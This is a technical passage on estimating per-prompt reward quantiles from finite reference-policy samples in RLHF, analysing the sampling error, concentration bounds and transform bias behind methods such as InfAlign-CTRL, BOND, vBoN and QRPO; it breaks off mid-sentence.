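# Estimating per-prompt reward quantiles from finite reference-policy samples

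## What a reward quantile is and why it has to be estimated

The reward quantile of a language model's answer is the share of a reference model's answers to the same prompt that score no higher. Several training methods from 2024 and 2025 use this share in place of the raw score. It runs from 0 to 1 on every prompt, whatever the scale of the raw scores. Nobody can compute it exactly, because the reference model can give too many different answers to score them all. Trainers therefore estimate it from a sample of its answers.

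### The training objective

The scores come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual procedure for training a language model to give answers that people prefer. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) divides it into three stages. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained model on human demonstrations. A frozen copy of this model usually serves as the reference policy, written π_ref ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for a model treated as a rule for choosing outputs). Next, annotators compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to give the preferred answer the higher score. Finally, developers train the policy π to earn high scores from the reward model without moving too far from the reference policy.

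For each prompt x, this last stage maximises

E_{y∼π}[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the score of answer y, and the average is over answers drawn from π. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities under π have moved from those under π_ref, and the weight β sets how strongly that change is penalised. The usual reason for the penalty, given in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a simple class of models, the penalised objective has the same solution as training on the demonstrations and the reward together, so the penalty also helps to preserve what the model learned in fine-tuning.

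The best possible policy under this objective has a closed form:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. It then divides by the partition function Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible answers, so that the probabilities sum to one. The exponential makes the scale of the score matter a great deal. At β = 0.1, a common setting, one extra point of score multiplies an answer's odds against another answer by e^10, or about 22,000.

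### From raw score to quantile

Training the reward model does little to determine that scale. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard formula for learning from comparisons, the probability that annotators prefer response y to y′ on prompt x is σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ), where σ is the logistic function. This probability depends only on the difference between two scores on the same prompt, so adding 5 to every score on one prompt does not change the training loss. A score of 2 on a cooking question therefore need not mean the same as a score of 2 on a question about tax law.

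Balashankar and colleagues checked how much this matters in practice, using a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data, a set of human comparisons of chatbot answers. They picked 10 test prompts at random, scored 100 answers to each from the reference policy, and plotted the scores against their ranks. On most prompts the points were well off the diagonal, where they would lie if raw scores already behaved like ranks, and the size of the gap varied with the prompt.

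Ten prompts and one reward model make a small sample, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) supports the same conclusion with far more answers per prompt. It examines four prompts with 8,192 scored answers each. All four score distributions had a longer tail on the low side, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22. They still departed from a bell curve after standardisation, which subtracts each prompt's mean score and divides by its standard deviation. Standardising the scores would therefore leave some of the mismatch.

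The quantile removes it. For a prompt x and an answer y,

F(x, y) = Pr_{y′∼π_ref}[ r(x, y′) ≤ r(x, y) ]

which is the probability that a fresh reference answer to the same prompt scores no higher than y. (Balashankar and colleagues call their version the "calibrated reward".)

Suppose that ten reference answers to a prompt score −1.8, −0.6, 0.1, 0.4, 0.9, 1.3, 1.7, 2.2, 2.9 and 4.1, and that a new answer scores 2.0. Seven of the ten score no higher, so the estimated quantile is 0.7. On another prompt, where all ten reference answers score between 5 and 9, the same score of 2.0 gets an estimate of 0. On the first prompt, an answer scoring 4.3 and one scoring 12 both beat all ten reference answers, so both get an estimate of 1. The estimate does not reflect the difference between their scores, an effect called saturation.

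Doubling all the scores in the example, or taking their exponentials, would leave the 0.7 unchanged. Balashankar and colleagues prove that this holds for any strictly increasing function of the reward, so a reward model only has to rank the answers to a prompt correctly.

If the reward model ranks answers in the wrong order, their quantiles will be in the wrong order too. In one experiment, they added the word "Sure" to the start of the preferred answers in the helpfulness training data, then to the start of the rejected answers at test time. The calibrated reward model remained more accurate than the uncalibrated one. This is puzzling because the transform preserves the order of any two answers to a prompt, so it should not by itself change which one scores higher. The gain presumably comes from something else in how they built the calibrated model, so it is weak evidence that quantiles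 themselves protect against a flawed reward model.

### Why the quantile is uniform, and what its average means

Draw a fresh answer from the reference policy itself. Its quantile is at most 0.3 exactly when its score falls in the lowest 30 per cent of reference scores, and by definition that happens with probability 0.3. The same argument works for any other number α between 0 and 1:

Pr_{y∼π_ref}[ F(x, y) ≤ α ] = α

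So F is uniformly distributed on [0, 1] under the reference policy. This holds for every prompt, reward model and reference policy, provided that the scores are continuous, meaning that two different answers practically never share a score. Real scores sometimes coincide. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) reports exact ties in 444 of 3,854 sets of five answers, which arose because the reward model ran in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps few significant digits.

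Under any other policy F is generally not uniform, and its mean then has a useful reading. Draw y from the trained policy and y′ from the reference policy. For a given y, the chance that y′ scores no higher is F(x, y), so averaging over y gives the probability that the trained policy wins the comparison:

win rate of π over π_ref = E_{y∼π}[ F(x, y) ]

The reference policy scores one half against itself, the mean of a uniform variable on [0, 1]. Developers often judge RLHF by this kind of win rate, so training a policy on F optimizes something close to the evaluation metric. The two are not identical because the judge in an evaluation is usually not the reward model from training. Balashankar and colleagues, for instance, trained with one model's scores and evaluated with those of a larger one.

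The identity also requires the opponent to be the reference policy. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) considers win rates against an arbitrary opponent and identifies a difficulty for policies that keep only answers above some quantile. If many of the opponent's answers score within a narrow band around the cutoff, a small error in estimating the cutoff from finitely many samples can change the win rate sharply.

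### What the methods do with the quantile

The most direct way to use F is to replace the raw score with it. Balashankar and colleagues' algorithm, InfAlign-CTRL (CTRL stands for "calibrate-and-transform reinforcement learning"), does this and can also transform F with a function Φ. It uses Φ(F) as the reward in PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that repeatedly samples answers from the current policy and adjusts the policy in small steps. If Φ leaves F unchanged, the objective becomes the win rate minus the KL penalty.

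Other choices of Φ suit models that will be sampled more than once per prompt. In best-of-N sampling, the system draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. An attacker may instead keep the least safe of N answers. When scores are continuous, the quantiles of the reference policy's answers are uniformly distributed, so the win rate after either procedure depends only on Φ, N and β, and not on the reward model or the language model. This let Balashankar and colleagues compare candidate transforms on a toy problem in which the "answers" are numbers between 0 and 1. Steep exponentials did best, such as e^(10F) for best-of-4 and −e^(−10F) for the attacker's worst-of-4. In training runs on real models, similar transforms raised best-of-N win rates by up to 3 per cent on helpfulness and 8 per cent on summarisation over the best competing method.

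Best-of-N also explains why two other methods use the logarithm of F. It gives good answers but costs N times as much computation whenever someone uses the model. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, and Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (vBoN for short), set out to train a policy whose single answer is as good as the best of N. With continuous scores, the distribution to imitate is

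π_BoN(y | x) = N · π_ref(y | x) · F(x, y)^(N−1)

For y to be the best of the N draws, each of the other N − 1 must score no higher, which happens with probability F for each draw. The factor N appears because y could be any of the N draws. The formula has the same form as the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. Substituting log F for the score and 1/(N − 1) for β turns the exponential into F^(N−1). Best-of-N is therefore the exact solution of an RLHF problem whose reward is the log quantile, and a larger N, like a smaller β, allows more movement away from the reference policy. The formula also gives a win rate of N/(N + 1) over a single reference answer, or 80 per cent for best-of-4.

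With the logarithm, the policy gains as much from raising an answer from the 5th to the 10th percentile as from raising one from the 50th to the 100th. Sessa and colleagues observe that this pushes the policy to avoid bad answers more than to find excellent ones.

The two methods approach the same target by different routes. Amini and colleagues minimise the divergence of the trained policy from the best-of-N distribution, with PPO as the optimiser. They also derive a simpler lower bound on their objective,

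(N − 1) · E_{y∼π}[ log F(x, y) ] − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

and find that models trained on the bound perform competitively with models trained on the full objective. BOND mixes two divergences. Part of its loss is ordinary fine-tuning on actual best-of-N samples, which on its own tends to spread probability too widely. The rest is a reinforcement-learning term with the log quantile as reward, which on its own can collapse the policy onto a few kinds of answer. The full BOND reward also contains a correction for repeated answers, but Sessa and colleagues saw little effect from it and dropped it. Anyone reimplementing the method should know that their paper is inconsistent about what remains: the reward appears in one section as the estimated quantile and in another as its logarithm.

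*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (QRPO; Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) uses uniformity for a different purpose. Taking logarithms in the formula for the optimal policy gives β · log(π_opt/π_ref) as the score minus β · log Z(x). If Z(x) were known, a trainer could fit the policy by plain regression, one answer at a time, on answers from any source. For raw scores it is not known, and sampling does not help much, because rare high scores dominate the sum after exponentiation. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that with normally distributed scores of standard deviation 1 and β = 0.1, a usable estimate would take around e^100 answers per prompt, a number with 44 digits. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative to reinforcement learning, avoids the problem by comparing two answers to the same prompt, so that Z(x) cancels. However, the trainer then learns only from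 which answer is better, and a pair of good answers looks much like a pair of bad ones.

With F as the reward the difficulty goes away. F is uniform under the reference policy, so the intractable sum becomes an elementary integral:

Z = ∫₀¹ e^(u/β) du = β( e^(1/β) − 1 )

The value is the same for every prompt and involves no sampling at all. QRPO then minimises the average over training answers of

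( F(x, y) − β log Z − β log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] )²

At the start of training the policy equals the reference policy, so the last term is zero. An answer then gains probability if F is above β log Z and loses probability if F is below it. This threshold is about 0.77 at β = 0.1, so only the top 23 per cent of answers drawn from the reference policy gain probability. At β = 0.01 it is about 0.95, and only the top 5 per cent gain.

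QRPO's optimal policy is also close to best-of-N. For small β, it concentrates near F = 1, where F and log F rise at almost the same rate. Matrenok and colleagues therefore interpret it as an approximation to best-of-N with N = 1/β + 1, which means best-of-11 at β = 0.1. The win rates calculated from the two distributions are 0.90 for QRPO and 0.92 for best-of-11, so the approximation is decent at that setting. QRPO can also use a transform of F, whose constant Z comes from a similar integral. In preliminary experiments, log F did slightly worse than F.

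### Counting instead of computing

All four methods need a number that they cannot evaluate. The exact F(x, y) is a sum of reference probabilities over every possible answer that scores no higher than y. In its place they draw K answers y₁, …, y_K from the reference policy, score them and count:

F̂(x, y) = (1/K) · Σᵢ 1{ r(x, yᵢ) ≤ r(x, y) }

The term 1{·} is 1 when the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise. The 0.7 in the earlier example is this estimate with K = 10. The reference samples depend on the prompt but not on the answer being judged, so a trainer can generate and score them once, store the K scores for each prompt, and compare every later answer with them. InfAlign-CTRL and offline QRPO compute these scores before training begins.

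The formula leaves several decisions to the trainer, including the choice of K, which ranges from 1 to 100 in the training runs of QRPO, BOND and InfAlign. F̂ can take only K + 1 different values, which can be very coarse. In QRPO with β = 0.01 and K = 10, an answer clears the threshold of 0.95 only if it matches or beats all ten reference samples. The trainer also needs a rule for ties. QRPO and BOND count an equal score in full, vBoN does not count it, and InfAlign counts it as half.

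The transform applied to F̂ changes the effect of estimation error as well as the objective. An error in F̂ that is harmless when F̂ itself is the reward can become large after taking a logarithm, and the logarithm has no finite value at F̂ = 0.

A reward quantile also depends on the reference policy, which InfAlign-CTRL, vBoN and QRPO keep fixed throughout a training run in their original experiments. The practical version of BOND instead compares answers with a moving average of the policy being trained, so an answer of unchanged quality gets a lower quantile as the policy improves.

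## Counting reference samples: the size of the sampling error

Estimating the reward quantile F of a single answer is like estimating the bias of a coin from K tosses, so the size of the error follows from elementary probability. Training complicates this because many answers share the same K reference samples, and trainers often keep those samples for a whole run.

### The error for a single answer

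The indicator in the formula for F̂ equals 1 with probability F and 0 otherwise, so its mean is F and its variance is F(1 − F). Averaging K independent indicators keeps the mean and divides the variance by K:

E[ F̂ ] = F

SD( F̂ ) = √( F(1 − F) / K )

Matrenok and colleagues derive the same expression for QRPO. The estimate is unbiased, and halving its error takes four times as many samples. The formula gives these standard deviations:

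| K | F = 0.5 | F = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.022 |
| 200 | 0.035 | 0.015 |

With K = 3 samples, the estimated quantile of a median answer has a standard deviation of 0.29. The true quantiles of reference answers are uniform on [0, 1], so their standard deviation is also 0.29. The sampling error for a median answer is therefore as large as the spread of quantiles among reference answers.

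The errors in the right-hand column are smaller, but near the top of the scale the distance to 1 often matters more than F itself. Only 5 per cent of reference answers beat an answer at F = 0.95. With K = 20, the standard deviation is about 0.05, as large as the distance to 1, and there is a 36 per cent chance that the answer beats all twenty samples and its estimate saturates at 1. Estimating that 5 per cent with a standard deviation of half a percentage point would take 1,900 samples.

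The effect of an error in F̂ also depends on β. QRPO trains the policy towards a log-probability ratio of (F̂ − β log Z)/β, which divides any error in F̂ by β. An error of 0.05, typical for a median answer at K = 100, changes the target probability by a factor of about 1.6 at β = 0.1 and about 150 at β = 0.01.

All of this assumes that the reference samples are independent of the answer. Matrenok and colleagues point out that reusing the reference samples as training answers can save computation, but this breaks the assumption if an answer stays in its own comparison set. The answer's comparison with itself always counts as a success, so the mean of the estimate rises from F to F + (1 − F)/K. For a median answer, the mean is 0.505 at K = 100 and 0.67 at K = 3. At K = 1, every answer gets a quantile of 1. Comparing each answer with only the other K − 1 samples removes the bias, but requires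 at least two samples per prompt.

### A bound for every answer to a prompt

A standard deviation describes one answer chosen in advance. A policy in training produces many answers to each prompt, and a trainer may want a guarantee that covers all of them together. Balashankar and colleagues get one from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, a 1956 result whose exact constant Pascal Massart established in 1990. For a given prompt x and any δ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

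max over y of | F̂(x, y) − F(x, y) | ≤ √( log(2/δ) / (2K) )

The bound does not depend on the number of possible answers, because F̂ and F depend on an answer only through its score. Each is a single rising curve over the range of scores, and the inequality limits the largest vertical gap between them. The bound holds for any score distribution.

For 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05 and log(2/δ) is about 3.69. Balashankar and colleagues use K = 100, which gives a bound of 0.14. With 20 samples the bound is 0.30, and with three it is 0.78, which barely constrains a number between 0 and 1. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.05 requires 738 samples.

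Covering every answer at once takes roughly twice as many samples as covering a single median answer. For the median answer, the normal approximation gives a 95 per cent margin of 0.10 at K = 100, and a margin of 0.05 needs about 384 samples. The DKW bound allows the same margin everywhere, so it is much looser than necessary near the top of the scale. At F = 0.95 and K = 100, two standard deviations come to about 0.04, while the bound gives 0.14. At its usual settings, QRPO raises the probability only of answers above a threshold of 0.77 or more, so the bound overstates the error where accuracy matters most for QRPO.

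The guarantee holds for one prompt at a time. Across a training set, up to 5 per cent of prompts may have a larger error somewhere on their curve. Covering all prompts at once requires dividing δ by the number of prompts. In their film review experiment, Amini and colleagues train on 5,000 prompts with 200 samples each. The bound is 0.10 for one of those prompts and 0.17 for all 5,000 together. Keeping the error to at most 0.05 on every prompt would take 2,442 samples per prompt. That is only 3.3 times the number needed for one prompt, because the required sample size grows logarithmically with the number of prompts. Few people training a model would want to draw that many samples, because training averages over prompts and can tolerate bad estimates on some of them.

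Amini and colleagues also tried to measure the estimation error directly. For each of the 5,000 prompts, they compared the curve estimated from 600 samples with one estimated from fewer. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest vertical gap between the two curves to test whether both sets of samples come from the same distribution. The test rejected the hypothesis that they do for 6.14 per cent of prompts with 5 samples, 1.14 per cent with 100 and none with 250. They took this as a sign that the estimate stops changing at about 250 samples.

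The test cannot support that conclusion. Both samples come from the same reference policy, so the hypothesis is true by construction, and a test at the 5 per cent level should reject it about 5 per cent of the time whatever the sample size. The rejection rate would fall as the sample grows if the smaller sample were part of the 600, because the two curves would share more of their data. Under that assumption, the standard large-sample formula predicts rejection rates of 3.9 per cent at 20 samples, 1.1 per cent at 100 and 0.1 per cent at 200. The reported rates are 4.02, 1.14 and 0.06 per cent. The match suggests that the test results mostly reflect the overlap. The DKW bound at 250 samples is still 0.09.

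### Errors that answers to a prompt share

Suppose that two answers to the same prompt have true quantiles that differ by d. If the trainer scores both against the same K samples, the gap between their estimates is the share of samples whose scores fall between the two. Each sample does so with probability d, so the estimated gap has mean d and variance

d(1 − d) / K

For two answers at quantiles 0.45 and 0.55, the variance of the difference between their estimated quantiles is 0.09/K when both estimates use the same K reference samples. With a separate set of K samples for each answer, it would be 0.495/K, more than five times as much. Sharing helps because an unusually weak set of reference samples raises both estimates together.

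Using the same reference samples for both answers also preserves their order. The better answer beats every sample that the worse one beats, so its estimate can never be lower. With separate sets of three samples, the answer at quantile 0.45 would get a higher estimate than the one at 0.55 about a quarter of the time.

The two estimates can still tie, which happens when no sample falls between them:

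Pr( tie ) = (1 − d)^K

Two answers whose true quantiles differ by d = 0.1 receive the same estimate 73 per cent of the time at K = 3 and 12 per cent of the time at K = 20. With three samples, the estimated gap is either zero or at least a third of the scale, though it still averages 0.1. A method that learns from differences between similar answers therefore gets a sparse signal at small K, even though the estimates never reverse the order of the two answers.

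Reinforcement-learning algorithms often subtract a baseline, usually an estimate of the average reward, from each reward to reduce the noise in their updates. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), for example, samples a group of answers to a prompt and subtracts the group's mean reward. Subtracting such a per-prompt baseline from F̂ cancels any error the answers share but leaves the errors in the differences between their F̂ values.

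For answers drawn from the reference policy, subtracting a baseline averaged over many answers to the same prompt removes half of the error variance. With K reference samples, the error in the estimated quantile of an answer at true quantile F has variance F(1 − F)/K, which averages to 1/(6K) over a uniform F. The error in the prompt's average quantile, which the baseline removes, has variance 1/(12K). The baseline removes a larger share once the trained policy's answers lie close together in quantile, because their errors are then nearly identical.

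A baseline that averages over different prompts does not have this effect. Sessa and colleagues use the average return of the other generations in the batch as the baseline. In J-BOND, the practical version of their method, the policy generates one answer per prompt, so the other generations belong to different prompts and have unrelated errors.

An error shared by all answers to a prompt matters less for policy-gradient methods such as BOND and PPO than for QRPO. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer leaves the average policy-gradient update unchanged, because the policy's probabilities must sum to one. The shared error therefore adds noise to the updates without biasing them. QRPO's loss instead compares each F̂ with the fixed threshold β log Z. When the reference samples happen to be weak, all answers to that prompt look better than they are, and QRPO sets too high a target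 probability for each of them.

### Fresh samples and stored samples

Whether these errors fade during training depends on when the trainer draws the samples. J-BOND draws two fresh reference samples for each prompt at every step, while InfAlign-CTRL, vBoN and offline QRPO use stored ones.

QRPO's squared loss makes the difference easy to see. Write c for the two terms subtracted from F̂ in the loss, β log Z and β log(π/π_ref). Averaging over fresh reference samples gives

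E[ (F̂ − c)² ] = (F − c)² + F(1 − F)/K

The last term does not depend on the policy being trained, so training with fresh samples gives the same update on average as training with the true quantile, even at K = 1. The noise makes individual steps less reliable, but over T visits to the same answer the variance of the average estimate falls to F(1 − F)/(KT). Two fresh samples at each of 50 visits therefore give the same variance as 100 stored samples.

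With stored samples, F̂ for a given answer is the same in every epoch. The loss is smallest when the policy matches F̂ instead of F, so further passes over the data bring the policy closer to the wrong target. At β = 0.1 and K = 3, an error of one standard deviation in F̂ for a median answer changes the target probability by a factor of 18.

The damage from sampling error depends on how closely the policy fits individual prompts. Errors at different prompts are independent, so they behave like random label noise in supervised learning. A model averages over this noise if it learns general features of good answers, but not if it trains long enough to memorise particular answers. Averaging across prompts also matters for fresh samples, because few training runs visit a prompt 50 times.

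Errors in stored quantile estimates also persist from one run to the next. Amini and colleagues recommend computing the quantile function once and reusing it across runs, since practitioners usually repeat the optimisation to try different settings. Reuse saves computation and gives every setting the same targets, but the variation between repeated runs then understates the uncertainty unless each repetition draws new reference samples.

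The averaging argument for fresh samples holds only if the reward is linear in F̂. If the reward is a nonlinear function of F̂, such as a logarithm, fresh samples average to a biased reward. Sessa and colleagues call their two-sample estimate crude and for that reason replace the log quantile with a simpler reward. J-BOND could not store its samples anyway, because the policy that generates them changes at every step.

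In the closest experiment, Balashankar and colleagues compared InfAlign-CTRL, using 100 stored samples per prompt, with GRPO, which generated 100 answers per prompt during training and centred their rewards. They limited GRPO to two epochs so that both methods scored about the same total number of answers. Standard win rates were comparable, and InfAlign-CTRL did better when the models answered by best-of-4 sampling, so using 100 stored samples did not put it at a visible disadvantage. However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of storing samples, because GRPO also used raw rewards and sampled from the policy being trained.

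### Compared with estimating the partition function

QRPO accepts noise in F̂ in order to avoid estimating the partition function Z. Matrenok and colleagues defend this trade with the calculation behind their figure of e^100 answers per prompt. Let σ be the standard deviation of the normally distributed scores, and let the estimate Ẑ be the average of exp(r/β) over n reference samples. For large n the noise in the training target is

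SD( β log Ẑ ) ≈ (β/√n) · √( e^(σ²/β²) − 1 )

At σ = 1 and β = 0.1, the exponential is e^100, so n must be about that large to offset it. The paper rounds this to 10^40, but e^100 is closer to 3 × 10^43. By contrast, the noise in a quantile estimated from ten samples is at most 0.16.

A general theorem gives a lower figure, but one that is still impractical. Averaging exp(r/β) over reference answers is a case of importance sampling, which uses samples from one distribution to estimate a property of another. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves that the number of samples required is roughly the exponential of the KL divergence between the two distributions. Here, the divergence of the optimal policy from the reference policy is σ²/(2β²) for normal scores, or 50, so the estimate requires roughly e^50, or 5 × 10^21, samples. The optimal policy's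 typical score is ten standard deviations above the reference mean, and the reference policy produces a score that high about once in 10^23 answers.

The transition at e^50 is gradual in this example. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates the theorem with explicit inequalities that can be applied to the normal case. With e^10 samples, or about 22,000, the estimate has less than a 5 per cent chance of reaching even half the true Z. At e^100 samples, the inequalities guarantee an average relative error of at most 16 per cent. Matrenok and colleagues' figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of a safe sample size, and no feasible number of samples comes close to either threshold.

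Their plot of the two noise levels applies the noise formula at n = 10, but the formula holds only when n is much larger than e^(σ²/β²). For β = 0.1, it would give a standard deviation of about 10^20. With ten samples, β log Ẑ depends almost entirely on the highest score, and the highest of ten normal scores has a standard deviation of only 0.59. The main problem at small n is bias. The estimate averages about 1.3 when the true value is 5, because the sample contains none of the rare high scores that contribute most of Z.

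The choice of β matters even more. The comparison uses the same β for both rewards, but this lets the policy move much further from the reference policy with raw scores than with the quantile reward. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy has a KL divergence from the reference policy of 50 for raw normal scores and only 1.3 for the quantile reward. With raw scores, a divergence of 1.3 would require β = 0.62. The exponential in the noise formula would then fall from e^100 to about 14, and a thousand samples would estimate β log Z with a standard deviation of 0.07, compared with a spread of 1 in the scores. Relative to the spread of the reward, that is close to the precision of a quantile estimated from a thousand samples.

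Quantiles have a clearer advantage when the policy is allowed to move further from the reference. At β = 0.003, the lower of the two settings in QRPO's scaling experiment, the optimal policy has a divergence of 4.8. Reaching the same divergence with raw scores raises the exponential to about 15,000, and n would have to be well above that. With quantiles, Z has an analytic form, so computing it requires no samples at any β.

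The shape of the score distribution also affects how hard Z is to estimate. Matrenok and colleagues argue that any distribution with an infinite right tail behaves like the normal distribution or worse, but Z is easier to estimate when the tail thins out faster than the normal one. The four prompts described earlier, with 8,192 scored answers each, all had their longer tail on the low side. Matrenok and colleagues also limit their comparison to rewards that can be treated as continuous, leaving open how the noise compares when a reward takes only a few values.

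## Bias from taking logarithms, powers and exponentials of the estimate

F̂ is an unbiased estimate of F, but a curved function of F̂ is usually a biased estimate of the same function of F. Take an answer at the median and K = 2. The estimate is 0, 0.5 or 1 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so its mean is 0.5, as it should be. The mean of its square is 0.375, while the true square is 0.25. For a smooth transform Φ with second derivative Φ″, the leading term of the bias is

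E[ Φ(F̂) ] − Φ(F) ≈ Φ″(F) · F(1 − F) / (2K)

The sign depends on which way the curve bends: logarithms come out too low on average, exponentials and powers too high.

The bias shrinks like 1/K and the random error like 1/√K, so for a single answer the random error is usually larger. But training averages over many answers, which reduces the random error but not the bias. In effect, the trainer optimises the averaged transform E[Φ(F̂)] instead of Φ. If Φ rises with F, so does its averaged version, so better answers still score higher on average, and the bias changes only how much higher.

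### Logarithms and the problem of log 0

vBoN and BOND both call for log F. Amini and colleagues point out that the plug-in estimate log F̂ is biased by Jensen's inequality, under which the average of a logarithm is never above the logarithm of the average. They add that it is consistent, meaning that the error vanishes as K grows. The leading term of the bias is

−(1 − F) / (2KF)

With their 200 samples per prompt, the bias in log F is −0.0025 for a median answer and −0.05 for one at the 5th percentile. The best-of-N objective multiplies log F by N − 1, so for N = 100 the target log-probability of a median answer is too low by 0.25. The bias hardly matters for the good answers that best-of-N favours, because at F = 0.9 it lowers the target by only 0.03, while the random error in the target is 2.3.

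Bad answers cause more trouble. An answer that beats none of the K samples has F̂ = 0, whose logarithm is minus infinity, and this happens with probability

(1 − F)^K

For an answer at the 5th percentile, the probability that the estimate is zero is 36 per cent at K = 20 and 0.6 per cent at K = 100. Averaged over answers drawn from the reference policy, the probability is 1/(K + 1), which is 6 per cent with the 16 samples that Sessa and colleagues use in their summarisation experiments and 0.5 per cent with 200. With 200 samples, drawing one answer for each of 5,000 prompts at the start of vBoN training would produce about 25 zeros.

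The mean of log F̂ is minus infinity for every F below 1, because F̂ can be zero. The approximation above describes only the cases in which the answer beats at least one sample. Amini and colleagues present training on the estimate as maximising a lower bound on the true objective. For their simplified objective, which uses log F directly, that bound is minus infinity and so guarantees nothing unless the trainer handles estimates of zero.

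Their full objective stays finite because it uses the exact best-of-N probability for a finite set of possible answers, (F + π_ref)^N − F^N. At F̂ = 0 this equals π_ref^N, which is finite on a log scale but still extreme. Suppose N = 10, K = 200 and the answer has a log-probability of −50 under the reference policy. Its estimated log-probability under best-of-10 is about −95 if it beats one sample and −500 if it beats none, so a single reference sample can change the reward by about 400.

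The same problem would affect QRPO with log F as the reward. At K = 3, a quarter of reference answers would have an infinite regression target. Noisy low estimates may partly explain why the logarithm did slightly worse in Matrenok and colleagues' preliminary experiments, although their comparison does not isolate this effect.

### Finite estimates of the logarithm

Let c be the number of reference samples that score no higher than the answer, so that F̂ = c/K. The simplest fix is add-one smoothing, which replaces c/K with (c + 1)/(K + 1) and so keeps the logarithm from falling below −log(K + 1). However, the leading bias changes sign and keeps its size, so the estimate of log F is now too high by about (1 − F)/(2KF). Adding one half instead of one to both c and K cancels this leading term.

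No rule based on a fixed number of samples can remove the bias entirely. Whatever number a trainer assigns to each value of c, its mean is a polynomial in F of degree at most K, and a polynomial cannot go to minus infinity at F = 0. An unbiased estimate does exist if the number of samples can vary, as van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma (2020) show in *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling*. Their problem comes from cognitive science, where a researcher can simulate a model of behaviour but cannot compute the probability of an observed response. They run the simulator until its output matches the observation. If the first match comes on draw k, the estimate of the log-probability is

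−( 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(k − 1) )

or 0 if k = 1. They prove that the estimate is unbiased and has the lowest variance an unbiased estimate can have.

For reward quantiles, a "match" is a reference answer that scores no higher than the answer being judged. The average number of draws until a match is 1/F, or two for a median answer and twenty for one at the 5th percentile. At the start of training, when the policy equals the reference policy, the average of 1/F over its answers is infinite, because a few very bad answers need very many draws. Any practical version would need to cap the number of draws, which brings back some bias. Later in training the method needs fewer draws, averaging only 1.3 per answer once the policy has reached the best-of-4 distribution. Each answer needs fresh draws, so a set of reference scores can't be stored once and reused.

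With K stored samples, a trainer can apply the same rule to every possible ordering of the samples and average the results, stopping at K if no match appears. The average simplifies to

−( 1/(c + 1) + 1/(c + 2) + … + 1/K )

which is finite even at c = 0. Its bias is tiny except for poor answers. The table compares the average of each estimate at K = 20, calculated from the binomial distribution.

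| Estimate of log F | F = 0.05 | F = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| True value | −3.00 | −0.69 |
| log(c/K) | infinite in 36% of draws | −0.72 |
| Add one to c and K | −2.47 | −0.67 |
| Add one half to c and K | −2.84 | −0.69 |
| Averaged sequential rule | −2.79 | −0.69 |

All three repairs reduce the penalty for the worst answers. Answers at the 5th and 0.1th percentiles will both often beat none of 20 samples, and then they get the same reward, so the logarithmic reward discourages bad answers less strongly.

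In their summarisation experiment, Amini and colleagues instead obtained a smooth reward by fitting a curve of the form −a·e^(−bx), where x is the raw score, to the estimates of log F from 200 samples. The curve is finite everywhere and keeps rising above the highest sample, so it also avoids saturation. But a curve of this form assumes that the scores follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a long tail on the high side. The four heavily sampled prompts described earlier all had their longer tail on the low side.

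The mismatch can be large even for symmetric scores. A Gumbel curve that matches normally distributed scores at the median and the 90th percentile gives log F ≈ −21 at the 1st percentile, where the true value is −4.6. A least-squares fit would spread the error differently but could not remove it, because the curve has only two parameters. The fitted reward also depends on the raw score values, so it can change when the scores are rescaled with a strictly increasing nonlinear function. Avoiding that dependence was a main reason for using quantiles.

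### J-BOND's two-sample reward

With only two samples per prompt from its comparison policy, J-BOND replaces the log quantile with a simpler rule: an answer gets −log 16, or about −2.77, if it scores below both samples, and 0 otherwise. Each sample beats the answer with probability 1 − F, so the mean reward is

−log 16 · (1 − F)²

Sessa and colleagues chose the constant so that the mean reward equals log F at the median, where both are −0.69. The two curves also cross near F = 0.11 and meet at F = 1. At F = 0.05 the mean reward is −2.50 and log F is −3.00. At F = 0.95 they are −0.007 and −0.051, so J-BOND's mean reward increases much less than log F when a good answer becomes an excellent one.

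These differences have little effect on the policy that the reward implies. J-BOND's target is the best-of-2 distribution, which has a win rate of 0.667 over a single answer from the comparison policy. The optimal policy for the mean J-BOND reward, with the matching KL penalty, has a win rate of 0.676. This calculation leaves out the imitation term and the extra KL penalty in the full algorithm. The rule is a good approximation on average, and its main weakness is noise. For a median answer, the reward has a standard deviation of 1.20, while moving from F = 0.5 to F = 0.9 raises the mean reward by only 0.67.

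A graded rule would be less noisy. The averaged sequential rule with K = 2 gives −1.5, −0.5 or 0 for beating none, one or both of the samples, and its standard deviation at the median is 0.54. But it penalizes bad answers too little, and its optimal policy reaches a win rate of only 0.62 with the same KL penalty. Sessa and colleagues report no gains from also giving a separate reward to answers that fall between the two samples.

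### Exponentials

Balashankar and colleagues apply their transforms, such as e^(10F) for best-of-4, directly to F̂. The mean of e^(tF̂) has an exact formula:

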